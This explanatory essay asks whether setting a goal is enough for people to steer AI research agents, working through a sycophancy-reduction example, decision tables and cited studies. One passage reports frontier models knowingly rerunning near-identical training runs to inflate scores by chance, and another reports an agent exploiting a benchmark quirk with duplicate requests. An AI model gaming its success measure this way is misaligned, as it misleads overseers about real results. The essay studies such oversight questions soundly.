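# Is specifying the goal enough for humans to steer AI research agents?

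## What it means to steer an AI research agent

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps itself, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reporting the results. Most are language models with access to software tools, and many work on machine learning, where experiments are programs that the agent can run without a laboratory. People usually choose the problem and the measure of success, and the agent does much of the remaining work. Steering an agent means bringing its work into line with what people want. Whether choosing the problem and the measure is enough to do this depends on the evidence and on what "steer" and "enough" mean.

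### The research cycle

An AI research agent works in a cycle. It reads earlier studies, proposes a hypothesis, tests it, analyses the results and decides what to do next. After enough rounds, it writes a report. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist. A user names a subfield of machine learning, and the system builds an archive of research directions, each with a rationale and an experimental plan. It searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to existing work. It then runs experiments in four stages: a first investigation, the tuning of settings, the main research agenda, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. The best version from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. Finally, the system drafts a paper, and an automated reviewer grades it.

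Deciding what to do next is the least visible step. The agent in *PaperClaw* (2026) marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or inconclusive, uses those verdicts to propose new hypotheses, and stops when it has enough evidence for a paper. A user can step in at any stage. Inside a company, the cycle also includes deciding where to put people and computing power. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier laboratory into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement).

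By late 2026, agents handle the engineering in this cycle well and the judgment unevenly. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed at least one human intervention. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that on fixed research problems, the best model designed experiments more efficiently than the best human expert, reaching the same score with less than half the computation. Agents have done worse on open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but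 the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results.

### A running example

Suppose a team maintains a small chat model that is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear. It will, for instance, drop a correct answer as soon as a user objects. The team wants an agent to make the model less sycophantic without making it less useful, and writes a goal specification, the statement of goal, success measure and constraints that an agent receives before it starts:

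> Reduce sycophancy in our chat model. In 40 percent of test conversations, it now abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Bring this down to 10 percent or lower. The model's score on our general knowledge test must not fall by more than one point. Spend at most $3,000 on compute and finish within a week.

This paragraph is fairly careful. It defines success with a number and guards against the obvious side effect. But the project involves at least a dozen decisions, and the paragraph settles only a few of them.

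| Decision | Does the specification fix it? |
|---|---|
| Which problem to work on, in which model | Yes |
| How large an improvement counts as success | Yes |
| Which kind of sycophancy matters | In part: caving on facts, but not flattery or uncritical sympathy |
| What "useful" covers | In part: general knowledge, but not tone, refusals or openness to correction |
| Which earlier work to read, which hypotheses to try | No |
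| How to run the test: length of replies, number of conversations, kind of pushback | No |
| Which method to use | No |
| What good disagreement sounds like in the training examples | No |
| Which runs to repeat, trust or discard | No |
| How to choose among versions that all pass | No |
| When to stop | In part: budget and deadline, but not whether to go on after reaching 10 percent |
| What to put in the report | No |

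Each "no" marks an open choice, a decision that the specification leaves to whoever does the work. Real projects have open choices too. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve researchers and research engineers who all used coding agents daily or nearly so. The interviewees reported that their written plans constrained the overall task but left agents to choose which directions to pursue, which hypotheses to prioritize and how to resolve ambiguities. All twelve had trouble reconstructing afterwards what an agent had chosen and why.

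Research on sycophancy suggests that these rows can matter a great deal, even one that looks as technical as reply length. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that a model with no room to finish its reasoning has something like a single tendency to change its answer, so training it not to cave also stops it from correcting its own mistakes. With room to reason, the two behaviours become separate. An agent that keeps test replies short to save money could therefore settle on a method that makes the model stubborn, and nothing in its results would reveal the harm. The team's guard on usefulness would not catch it either, because a general knowledge test does not measure whether a model revises its answers when it receives well-supported information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares models and simple remedies, and finds that models which defer less to users also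 tend to make fewer such revisions. The training examples can also cause problems. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that a model trained to push back can end up criticising users who did nothing wrong.

### Problems, measures and values

Problem formulation means deciding what question to pursue, what counts as success and which constraints apply. Solution generation means producing and testing candidate answers. In a simple division of work, people formulate the problem and give the specification to the agent, which generates solutions. How well this division fits depends on the kind of problem.

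A well-structured problem has a definite starting point, a known set of permitted moves and a definite test of success. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) takes this definition from the cognitive scientist Herbert Simon and gives chess as an example. An ill-structured problem lacks one or more of these elements, so part of the work is finding out what the problem is. Many tasks for research agents come close to being well-structured, including those of Anthropic's automated researchers, which worked towards a fixed score. The sycophancy project is less well-structured than it looks. It has a starting model and a threshold, but the paragraph lists no permitted moves, and its test covers only part of what the team means by "useful".

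Roitblat argues that people usually turn an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one before AI touches it, and that a solution to the simplified problem may not solve the full one. This warning applies directly to the team's paragraph. He also claims that people do all the truly difficult work and leave the machine to adjust parameters, but that is much less true now than when he wrote it. For a workshop submission, Yamada and colleagues gave The AI Scientist little more than the workshop's broad theme, and it formulated its own hypotheses, although they selected the most promising outputs at each stage.

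A success measure is the score or test by which people judge an agent's results, and it may differ from what they want. In reward hacking, the agent exploits this difference by raising the measure in a way that the people who set it did not intend. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two frontier models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Both models made little progress and reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. In the sycophancy project, the equivalent would be to train the same model thirty times and submit the copy that scored best by chance.

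An agent can also disappoint people without any hacking, by honestly meeting the measure in a way they dislike. Such cases involve value specification, which is any decision, at any stage, that sets how much one outcome matters relative to another. The team made one when it accepted a loss of up to one point on the knowledge test. The agent makes another if it fills the training examples with terse refusals to budge, even if nobody thinks of that as a decision about values. Some open choices don't depend on values. One of the researchers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed found by accident that an experiment's code capped the sample at 20 cases instead of 2,000. People with quite different values would agree on how to correct that mistake, but they might not agree on whether a model should be warm or brief when it disagrees with a user.

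### When a specification is enough

A specification always leaves some choices open, but it doesn't need to settle those that nobody minds, such as which of two equally good programs an agent writes. It is reasonable to judge a specification by all the results that satisfy the stated goal and that the agent might actually return. The specification is enough to the extent that people would value these results about equally.

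In symbols, let R be that set of results and V(r) the value people place on a result r. The quantity of interest is the gap between the best and the worst member of the set:

G = max V(r) − min V(r), for r in R.

The agent's remaining choices hardly matter when the gap is near zero, but when it is large, they determine much of what people get, no matter who wrote the goal.

In this invented example, four methods all bring the model's caving rate to exactly 10 percent and stay within the limits on knowledge, money and time. The first is a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. The second is fine-tuning, which here means further training on sample dialogues in which the assistant keeps a correct answer. The third is activation steering, which shifts the model's internal signals while it runs. The fourth is reinforcement learning, which here rewards replies that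 a second model judges to be firm.

| Method | Curt replies | Refusals of ordinary questions | Cost | Team understands why it works | Value for programmers | Value for people in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15% | 2% | $500 | Partly | 66 | 36 |
| System prompt | 35% | 1% | $100 | Well | 62 | −8 |
| Activation steering | 10% | 12% | $300 | Partly | 53 | 33 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5% | 3% | $2,000 | Poorly | 49 | 39 |

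If the model will serve programmers, the team calculates each value by starting at 100 and subtracting one point for each percentage point of curt replies, two for each percentage point of refusals and one for each $100 spent. It also subtracts 10 points for partial understanding and 20 for poor understanding. Fine-tuning, for example, gets 100 − 15 − 4 − 5 − 10 = 66. If the model will serve people in distress, the team subtracts three points for each percentage point of curt replies, and everything else stays the same. Only differences between values matter, so the negative number has no special meaning.

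The four methods tie on the success measure. For programmers, the gap between the best and worst methods is 66 − 49 = 17 points. For people in distress, it is 39 − (−8) = 47 points, and reinforcement learning moves from last place to first. An agent that always takes the cheapest method that passes would return the system prompt, which scores 4 points below the best method for programmers and 47 below it for people in distress. The paragraph, the agent and the success score are the same in both cases, but the specification is close to enough for the first use and far from enough for the second.

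The team could repair its paragraph by adding that at most 10 percent of replies may be curt. That leaves activation steering and reinforcement learning, and the gap shrinks to 4 points for programmers and 6 for people in distress. But the new rule also excludes the two best methods for programmers. A small gap shows only that little depends on the agent's choices, so a badly chosen goal can pass the test with uniformly poor results. The test also requires people to have settled valuations to compare. If the team learns how much curtness bothers it only by reading curt replies, nobody can calculate the gap beforehand.

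*FIGS* (2026) reports an experiment close to this example. It compares two system prompts meant to reduce sycophancy, one strictly factual and one that adds proportionate warmth and tells the model to recognise what users disclose. With the warmer prompt, the sycophancy rate of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 64.4 to 24.9 percent. The factual prompt reduced it to about 7 percent, but the model then failed to give users fitting acknowledgement in about 42 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent under the warmer prompt. A team that had asked only for sycophancy to fall by half would have accepted either prompt, while one that had asked for the lowest possible rate would have got the factual prompt. The results also give some support for relying on specifications, since adding a second measure was enough to tell the two prompts apart, once somebody had thought of it.

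### Three senses of steering

People use "steering" to mean at least three things. One is fixing the outcome, as when the team demands a caving rate of 10 percent and gets it. Another is fixing the values used to trade off outcomes, so that the team chooses among the methods that meet the target according to its own view of curtness, refusals and cost. A third is keeping the ability to change course, which requires that people can see where the work is heading and can still redirect or halt it.

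A team can have one of these without the others. In the example, the team specifies the outcome completely but the trade-offs hardly at all. Another team might write down exact weights for curtness and cost, let the agent run unobserved for a week, and have no remedy when the weights turn out to be wrong. A team might also be able to stop the agent but not know what to stop. One researcher whom Suh and colleagues interviewed described an agent silently taking one of five possible paths where the choice "was a matter of taste". He could have intervened, but he did not know the agent was making a choice.

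*Atria Dawn* (2026), an account of an AI model that people and agents developed together, draws a similar distinction when it urges people to keep both the responsibility for defining the goal and the authority to adjust the work. That authority has two main parts. Direction-setting is deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation is approving consequential steps, such as a large training run or a release. OpenAI says people there still do both, setting priorities, judging which ideas to pursue and deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes to track how far people's role changes by measuring how autonomously agents carry out research tasks and what resources, starting with computing power, they may use for their own research directions without human approval.

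The claim that specifying the goal is enough can require more than agents reaching that goal, depending on what steering means. If steering means fixing the outcome, the claim is true almost by definition when agents are competent and honest. If it means fixing the values, the claim requires that acceptable results differ little from one another, or that the agent make the open choices much as people would have. If steering includes the ability to change course, a goal written at the start cannot be enough by itself, because people must also be able to see the choices while they can still reverse them.

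## The view that setting the goal is enough

The case for relying on a goal specification begins with an old division between ends and means. Aristotle remarked that a doctor deliberates about how to heal, not about whether to. Herbert Simon held that reason can show people how to reach a goal but cannot choose it for them. Applied to research agents, the argument is that people must decide what is worth having, because that depends on what they value. How to get it depends on facts, so whoever is best at finding out facts should do that part. Once people have decided what they want, any competent search serves them, and a better search serves them better. On this view, they lose nothing by handing the search over, and they gain time for formulating problems, which the cognitive scientists Ruairidh Battleday and Samuel Gershman call the hard problem of science.

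### What the argument needs

Setting the goal is enough if three conditions hold. First, the success measure is complete, meaning that two outcomes with the same score are worth the same to people and a higher score is never worse. Second, the agent cannot return a result that breaks the constraints. Third, people don't mind how the agent reached an outcome as long as it kept to the constraints.

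Under these conditions, the view can be proved. A result is an outcome o, with score s(o), reached by a method m. If people are indifferent to method, the result's value V(o, m) does not depend on m. If the measure is complete, the value depends only on the score, so V = f(s(o)), where f never falls as the score rises. With enforcement, the agent can return only permitted results. The permitted result with the highest score is at least as valuable as any other permitted result, and results with equal scores have equal value, so people need only worry about whether the agent searches well.

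In the running example, the four methods score the same on the measure but differ in value by up to 17 points for programmers and 47 for people in distress. If the team didn't care about understanding the method, the gap would shrink to 14 points for programmers but grow to 67 for people in distress, because reinforcement learning, which suits people in distress best, would no longer lose 20 points for being hard to understand. The problem therefore comes mostly from the incomplete measure, which records caving but not curtness or refusals. Someone who thinks setting the goal is enough can accept all this and reply that the team should have written a better specification.

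### Goals from people, methods from agents

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the work of the company's employees changes as they gain experience. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced employees are given a goal and design the approach themselves, for example to find out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior decide which problems are worth working on. In engineering, according to Anthropic, its model Claude can now work out how to solve an underspecified problem, so people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In both fields, it remains much weaker than people at choosing goals.

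Some of the best evidence comes from a task that nearly meets the three conditions. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Speed is the only goal, the checks enforce the constraint, and it matters little how the code gets faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

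Anthropic also gave agents a more open problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and recovered 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97 percent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic calls direction-setting their only meaningful role. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a high score on the chosen test may not bring everything a laboratory wants.

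Choosing the method also takes judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would do next. A judge model that could see how each session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better about 20 percent of the time. The comparison covers which step better advanced an investigation, so an agent could do well at it and still settle a trade-off between warmth and brevity differently from the team it works for.

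These results show that agents can increasingly do the work without people supplying the method. Whether people also keep control of the work is a separate question that depends on the three conditions. Anthropic's own argument is mainly about leverage. It puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work, so if people concentrate on that share while Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more research than before.

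### Drawing the boundary

Eric Drexler proposed a similar division of work in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time, rather than as the single agent with long-term goals that many writers had pictured. He argued that such services could also develop new AI, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any one system having that as its goal. Narrow limits reduce the damage a wrong choice can do. Limits offer less protection when an agent has a week, a budget and a broad aim, because they then allow many more choices.

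AutoResearch, a small public program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, divides the work between a person and an agent. The person edits program.md, which contains the instructions, and the agent edits train.py, the code that trains a small language model. The agent tests each change with a five-minute training run. If the change improves the model's predictions of unseen text, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, the agent reverts it and tries another. *The Age of Auto Research, and Other Certainties* argues that this arrangement is good because it frees researchers from low-level search and lets them look for problems that nobody has named yet.

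*The AutoResearch Moment* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides such a project into seven parts. The agent takes over much of one part, the search, and people remain responsible for the other six. The sycophancy team's paragraph covers only some of these.

| Part | In AutoResearch | In the team's paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Better prediction of unseen text | Caving down to 10 percent, with a limit on lost knowledge |
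| Instructions and permissions | program.md | No permissions stated |
| Search | Repeated edits to train.py | Left to the agent |
| Evidence | Logs of short runs and the changes kept | Two test scores |
| Budget | Five minutes per run | $3,000 and one week |
| Verification | Reruns and an audit before anyone relies on a result | Missing |
| Rule for release | How strong a gain must be to publish or release | Missing |

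He and colleagues defend a broader role for people than writing down a goal. Their "research director" also decides what evidence counts and when a claim is ready for release. They warn that an overnight search can worsen a model's performance in some languages and dialects, without anyone noticing, for a small gain on a narrow measure, so people must state beforehand which losses they will not accept.

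*The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a careful set-up can achieve. The team, at EPFL, wanted a faster consensus protocol, a procedure that computers holding copies of the same data use to agree on the order of changes. They gave an agent a failure model, a performance objective and a search budget, together with notes on published protocols, reusable code and tools for proving safety. In about 24 hours and for about $199, the agent produced a protocol that cut the average delay by 12.2 percent on write-heavy workloads and 33.3 percent on read-heavy ones, compared with the fastest existing alternative for each. An ordinary coding agent with a similar objective but without this support had made only marginal improvements, although the two trials were not a controlled comparison.

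Even in this case, the measure was incomplete. The agent sent duplicate requests over two connections to the same machine, which reduced delays because the benchmark drew a random delay for each connection separately. The researchers removed this trick before the final evaluation. The final protocol also increased the 99th-percentile delay, a standard measure of the slowest requests, by 13.8 percent on write-heavy workloads. An operator who cares more about the slowest requests than about the average might prefer the older protocol. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that experts have to set such priorities before the search and also inspect the agent's work during and after it.

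### Mathematics as the limiting case

The three conditions come closest to holding in machine-checked mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. People and AI systems write such proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The measure of success is whether the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. The kernel enforces the rules of logic, and anyone can list the axioms a proof uses. Lean's logic also treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so once somebody has stated a theorem formally, any valid proof will do.

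In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture concerned smooth spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere topologically, meaning that a continuous map with a continuous inverse connects the two. It held that every such space also matches the sphere smoothly, through a map that is smooth in both directions. The second requirement is stricter. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) gives the example of y = x³, which is smooth and reversible, but whose inverse, the cube root, has no finite derivative at zero. To refute the conjecture, the model needed a single smooth space that matches the sphere topologically but not smoothly.

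*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the formal statement adapts one from Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. It also reports that the downloaded Lean files contain about 328,000 lines. Nobody had to approve the constructions and lemmas in those lines for the answer to count. This is the strongest example for the view because people had fixed the question, and nothing the model did could change what would count as an answer.

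The Riemann hypothesis is another example. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof consisting of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day. Four days later, a rewrite appeared that proved the same theorems in about 113,000 lines. Both versions answer the formal question equally well.

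The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement captures the question people had in mind. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this quickly, but would find it much harder to check the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In a pilot study reported in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19 percent of one system's automatic formalisations of graduate-level mathematics departed from the original meaning.

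A correct formal theorem can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI's Poincaré papers argue that infinitely many exotic spheres exist, but the Lean theorem proves only that one exists. In September, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an external force acts on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) considers this result less interesting than the version without a force, and probably much easier to prove. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean proof with the written one and found that they use different estimates and, in places, different arguments. They conclude that the Lean proof shows that the theorem is correct, but not that the written argument is correct.

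A proof can be correct without teaching anything, and many mathematicians care about the method. OpenAI found two routes to the Poincaré result. Lean has checked the one that relies on a count of objects called monopoles. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison helped define while working as a research mathematician. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was especially excited about the second route, regretted that it had no Lean proof and started a project to write one, even though the first route already had one.

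Something similar happened after OpenAI proved in October that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would have disrupted the expected pattern of prime numbers, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes an emerging competition to find the shortest and simplest version of the proof. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, produced a three-page version while trying to use more elementary methods. Hales, by contrast, says he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability, which any formal proof offers. Two valid proofs therefore differ little by his standard, though they may differ greatly by Morrison's.

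A theorem's statement also doesn't show who deserves the credit. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts under its own name, with no human authors. It did the same with the Poincaré papers, one of which follows a programme that Morrison helped to develop. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating among mathematicians before the company announced its September result. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

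A defender of the view can answer that simplicity and insight are just further goals. Several mathematicians who shortened the Landau–Siegel proof used AI models to do it, after deciding that they wanted something simpler. This answer works whenever people notice what is missing and can describe it.

### Inferring what people meant

Few teams outside mathematics can write a complete goal. The usual reply is that a capable agent doesn't need one, because it can infer what the team meant. OpenAI takes this approach in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It wants them to serve what people value, within boundaries it sets, and to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of those values. An agent can then combine an instruction with other evidence of what people want, such as who uses the product and what the team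 has chosen before.

In the sycophancy project, suppose the agent knows how the team weighs curtness, refusals, cost and understanding for each audience, but not which audience the model will serve. Let p be the probability that it will serve people in distress. The expected value of each method is then:

- Fine-tuning: 66 − 30p
- System prompt: 62 − 70p
- Activation steering: 53 − 20p
- Reinforcement learning: 49 − 10p

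Fine-tuning is the best choice unless p is above 0.85, so an agent that considers both audiences equally likely would choose it. Fine-tuning is the best method for programmers and only 3 points short of the best for people in distress, and choosing it avoids the 47-point loss that the cheapest passing method can cause. Asking the team about the audience would gain only another 1.5 points on average, so even uncertain inference can close most of the gap.

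But this calculation holds only if the agent knows the team's weights. Suppose the agent thinks the request to stop caving means the team wants blunt firmness, so it deducts nothing for curt replies. It would then value the system prompt at 97 and fine-tuning at 81 and choose the system prompt for either audience, and the 47-point loss would return. In this example, one wrong guess about the team's priorities does more harm than complete uncertainty about the audience.

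An agent can best infer what a team wants when almost any team would want the same thing. A capable agent can work out without being told that no team wants an accidental cap on its sample, a score that comes from picking the luckiest of thirty runs, or a chat model that can no longer correct its own mistakes. In Anthropic's most striking example of an open-ended task, the goal was similarly obvious, since any team would want its training jobs to stop crashing. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the system with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix.

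People can also make the same request for different purposes. Bastounis and colleagues describe a user who gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The user had factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation. That proof helps someone who wants to know whether the inequality is true, but it could mislead someone who wants to know whether their own argument works, unless the chatbot points out the correction.

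An agent may also fail to suspect that the goal itself is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an AI agent that checked three false formal statements several times without recognizing that they were false. It kept reporting unfinished proofs and proposing bigger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. This happened in early 2026, and newer agents may be quicker to question a faulty goal. But if the goal is a poorly chosen balance between firmness and warmth, there is no counterexample for them to find.

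An agent that is better at inferring intentions still cannot infer a preference that nobody has formed. If team members have never compared a curt correction with a gentle one, or would disagree about which is better, their paragraph has no settled intention behind it. The agent can choose for them, or it can show them examples of both and ask, in which case the team will be deciding what it wants after the work has begun.

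## The view that values are settled while the problem is being solved

A rival view is that teams normally settle part of their goal after handing the project over, because much of what people care about takes shape as somebody chooses methods, reads evidence and compares drafts. Whoever does that work therefore also decides part of what it is for. There are three arguments for this view, from planning theory, the philosophy of science and the psychology of choice. Each could be right even if the other two were wrong, and they have different consequences for a team that wants to write a better specification.

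### Problems that people understand only through solutions

In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, described "wicked problems". A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no clear point at which it is solved, and its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. In one of their examples, someone who defines poverty as low income has to ask what causes low incomes. The answer might be a weak economy, poor schooling or bad health, and each answer suggests a different remedy and different facts to collect. Rittel and Webber concluded that a planner would need to think of every possible solution before they could fully describe such a problem.

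The argument assumes that a full statement of a problem includes everything people need to judge any solution to it, that what they need depends on the kind of solution, and that nobody can list all the kinds of solution in advance. In the running example, a team that expects the agent to rewrite the system prompt might think of limiting curt replies, because a prompt that demands firmness tends to produce them. It would have little reason to limit refusals of ordinary questions, which become a serious problem only with activation steering, a method the team may never have heard of.

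Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, described this process in more detail in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He analysed a session in which an architecture student, Petra, could not fit her design for a school onto a sloping site. Her teacher, Quist, drew L-shaped classrooms stepping down the slope to see what would follow. The new arrangement produced a gallery that neither the site nor the brief required, and Quist came to treat it as the main feature of the building. He had not set out to design a gallery, and saw that one was worth having only after his trial drawing produced it.

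The sycophancy team could learn in the same way. Suppose the agent's first version of the model keeps its position in nearly every test but lectures the user each time. The team reads the replies and realises it wants the model to acknowledge what is right in an objection before disagreeing with the rest. Nobody had thought to require this, so the agent will have a different goal for the next version.

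Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, build a similar cycle into their definition of intelligence. A person or machine tries something, meets resistance from the material or from other people, changes its view of the problem and tries again. They accept that agents with software tools revise their plans when something fails, but argue that no current agent frames the problem it is solving. That claim seems too strong for systems that choose their own hypotheses, as The AI Scientist did for its workshop paper. But an agent that revised only its plans would keep looking for firmer replies and miss what Quist would have noticed. If it also revised its aim, it would be deciding what the team wants.

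A defender of specifications can point out that requirements need not mention solutions. A limit of 10 percent on curt replies applies to every method, including those nobody has invented yet. The team could also run a small pilot and set the goal after learning from it. Both suggestions help, but the first works only for side effects that somebody has anticipated. Under a catch-all rule that nothing else may get worse, somebody must still decide what counts as worse, and an agent that applied the rule strictly might have to reject all four methods. The pilot works better because the team does part of the solving before it finalizes the goal, which Rittel and Webber thought unavoidable. The two sides then disagree mainly about how much a pilot can reveal, and experiments on designers bear on that.

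The argument applies to tasks in which different kinds of solution have different side effects, such as changing a chat model's manner or designing a benchmark. It is weak when one test measures everything that matters. Rittel and Webber used mathematics and chess as examples of "tame" problems, and making training code faster without changing its output is similar. Some features of wicked problems also don't carry over to AI research. Planners often get only one attempt, because a city cannot build a motorway just to see how it turns out, whereas the sycophancy team can discard a version and train another for a few hundred dollars.

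### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values enter science even after the problem is fixed. Earlier writers had said that scientists make value judgments when they choose what to study. Their opponents replied that this choice comes before the science begins and so is not part of its method. Defenders of goal specification now separate the goal from the search in much the same way. Rudner therefore looked for values inside the method. He argued that to accept or reject a hypothesis, scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, because it never proves a hypothesis completely. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

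Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, who revived the argument around 2000, compares hospitals with courts in a passage that *Gatekeeping* (2026) quotes. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while a court lets some guilty people go to convict fewer innocent ones.

A short calculation makes the principle exact. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, C1 the cost of accepting it if it is false and C2 the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

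- Accepting: (1 − p) × C1
- Rejecting: p × C2

Accepting is better when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, accepting it requires a probability above 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, a probability above 0.5 is enough. The evidence determines the probability, p, but not how bad the errors are, C1 and C2.

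An agent makes this judgment whenever it picks a significance level, the rate of false alarms that a statistical test allows. Suppose the sycophancy agent has trained a promising version and wants to know whether it has become stubborn. The old model refuses to accept 20 percent of users' valid corrections. Suppose that, before the test, the new version is equally likely to be sound, with the same refusal rate, or stubborn, with a rate of 30 percent. The agent runs 100 conversations in which users correctly point out a mistake, and counts the refusals. The best cut-off for calling the version stubborn depends on how bad it would be to reject a sound version and how bad it would be to accept a stubborn one.

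| Cost of keeping a stubborn version | Cost of discarding a sound version | Keep if probability of being sound exceeds | Discard at | Sound versions discarded | Stubborn versions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 21 refusals | 44% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 refusals | 13% | 11% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 29 refusals | 2% | 38% |

The share of sound versions discarded is the significance level. Many fields use 5 percent by convention, and an agent that follows them would discard the version at 28 refusals and keep 30 percent of stubborn versions. Under these assumptions, that cut-off is best only if discarding a sound version is about three to six times as bad as keeping a stubborn one. A team about to release the model would probably consider keeping a stubborn version worse. The goal specification did not include a significance level, so an agent could settle this trade-off by using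 the default in a statistics package.

Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, use the same kind of reasoning to work backwards from a threshold to the values that would justify it. They caution that whoever chose the threshold may not have had those values in mind. The values a threshold implies also depend on how common the condition is. In their tuberculosis example, the test and the relative badness of each error stay the same, but the best false-positive rate is about 2 percent in the United States, 10 percent in Romania and 78 percent in a Zambian province where the disease is much more common. Similarly, if the sycophancy agent had thought stubbornness only 10 percent likely before the test, the cut-off of 28 would suit a team that considers keeping a stubborn version about twice as bad as discarding a sound one.

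More evidence shrinks the problem. With 1,000 conversations instead of 100, the agent could bring both error rates in this example below 0.1 percent, and it would hardly matter how much worse one error is than the other. Test conversations are cheap, so a sensible agent would often run more of them. Toxicologists can't gather more evidence so easily. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, cites a price of about $3 million for one two-year cancer study with 200 rats. A laboratory that can afford only one large training run is in much the same position.

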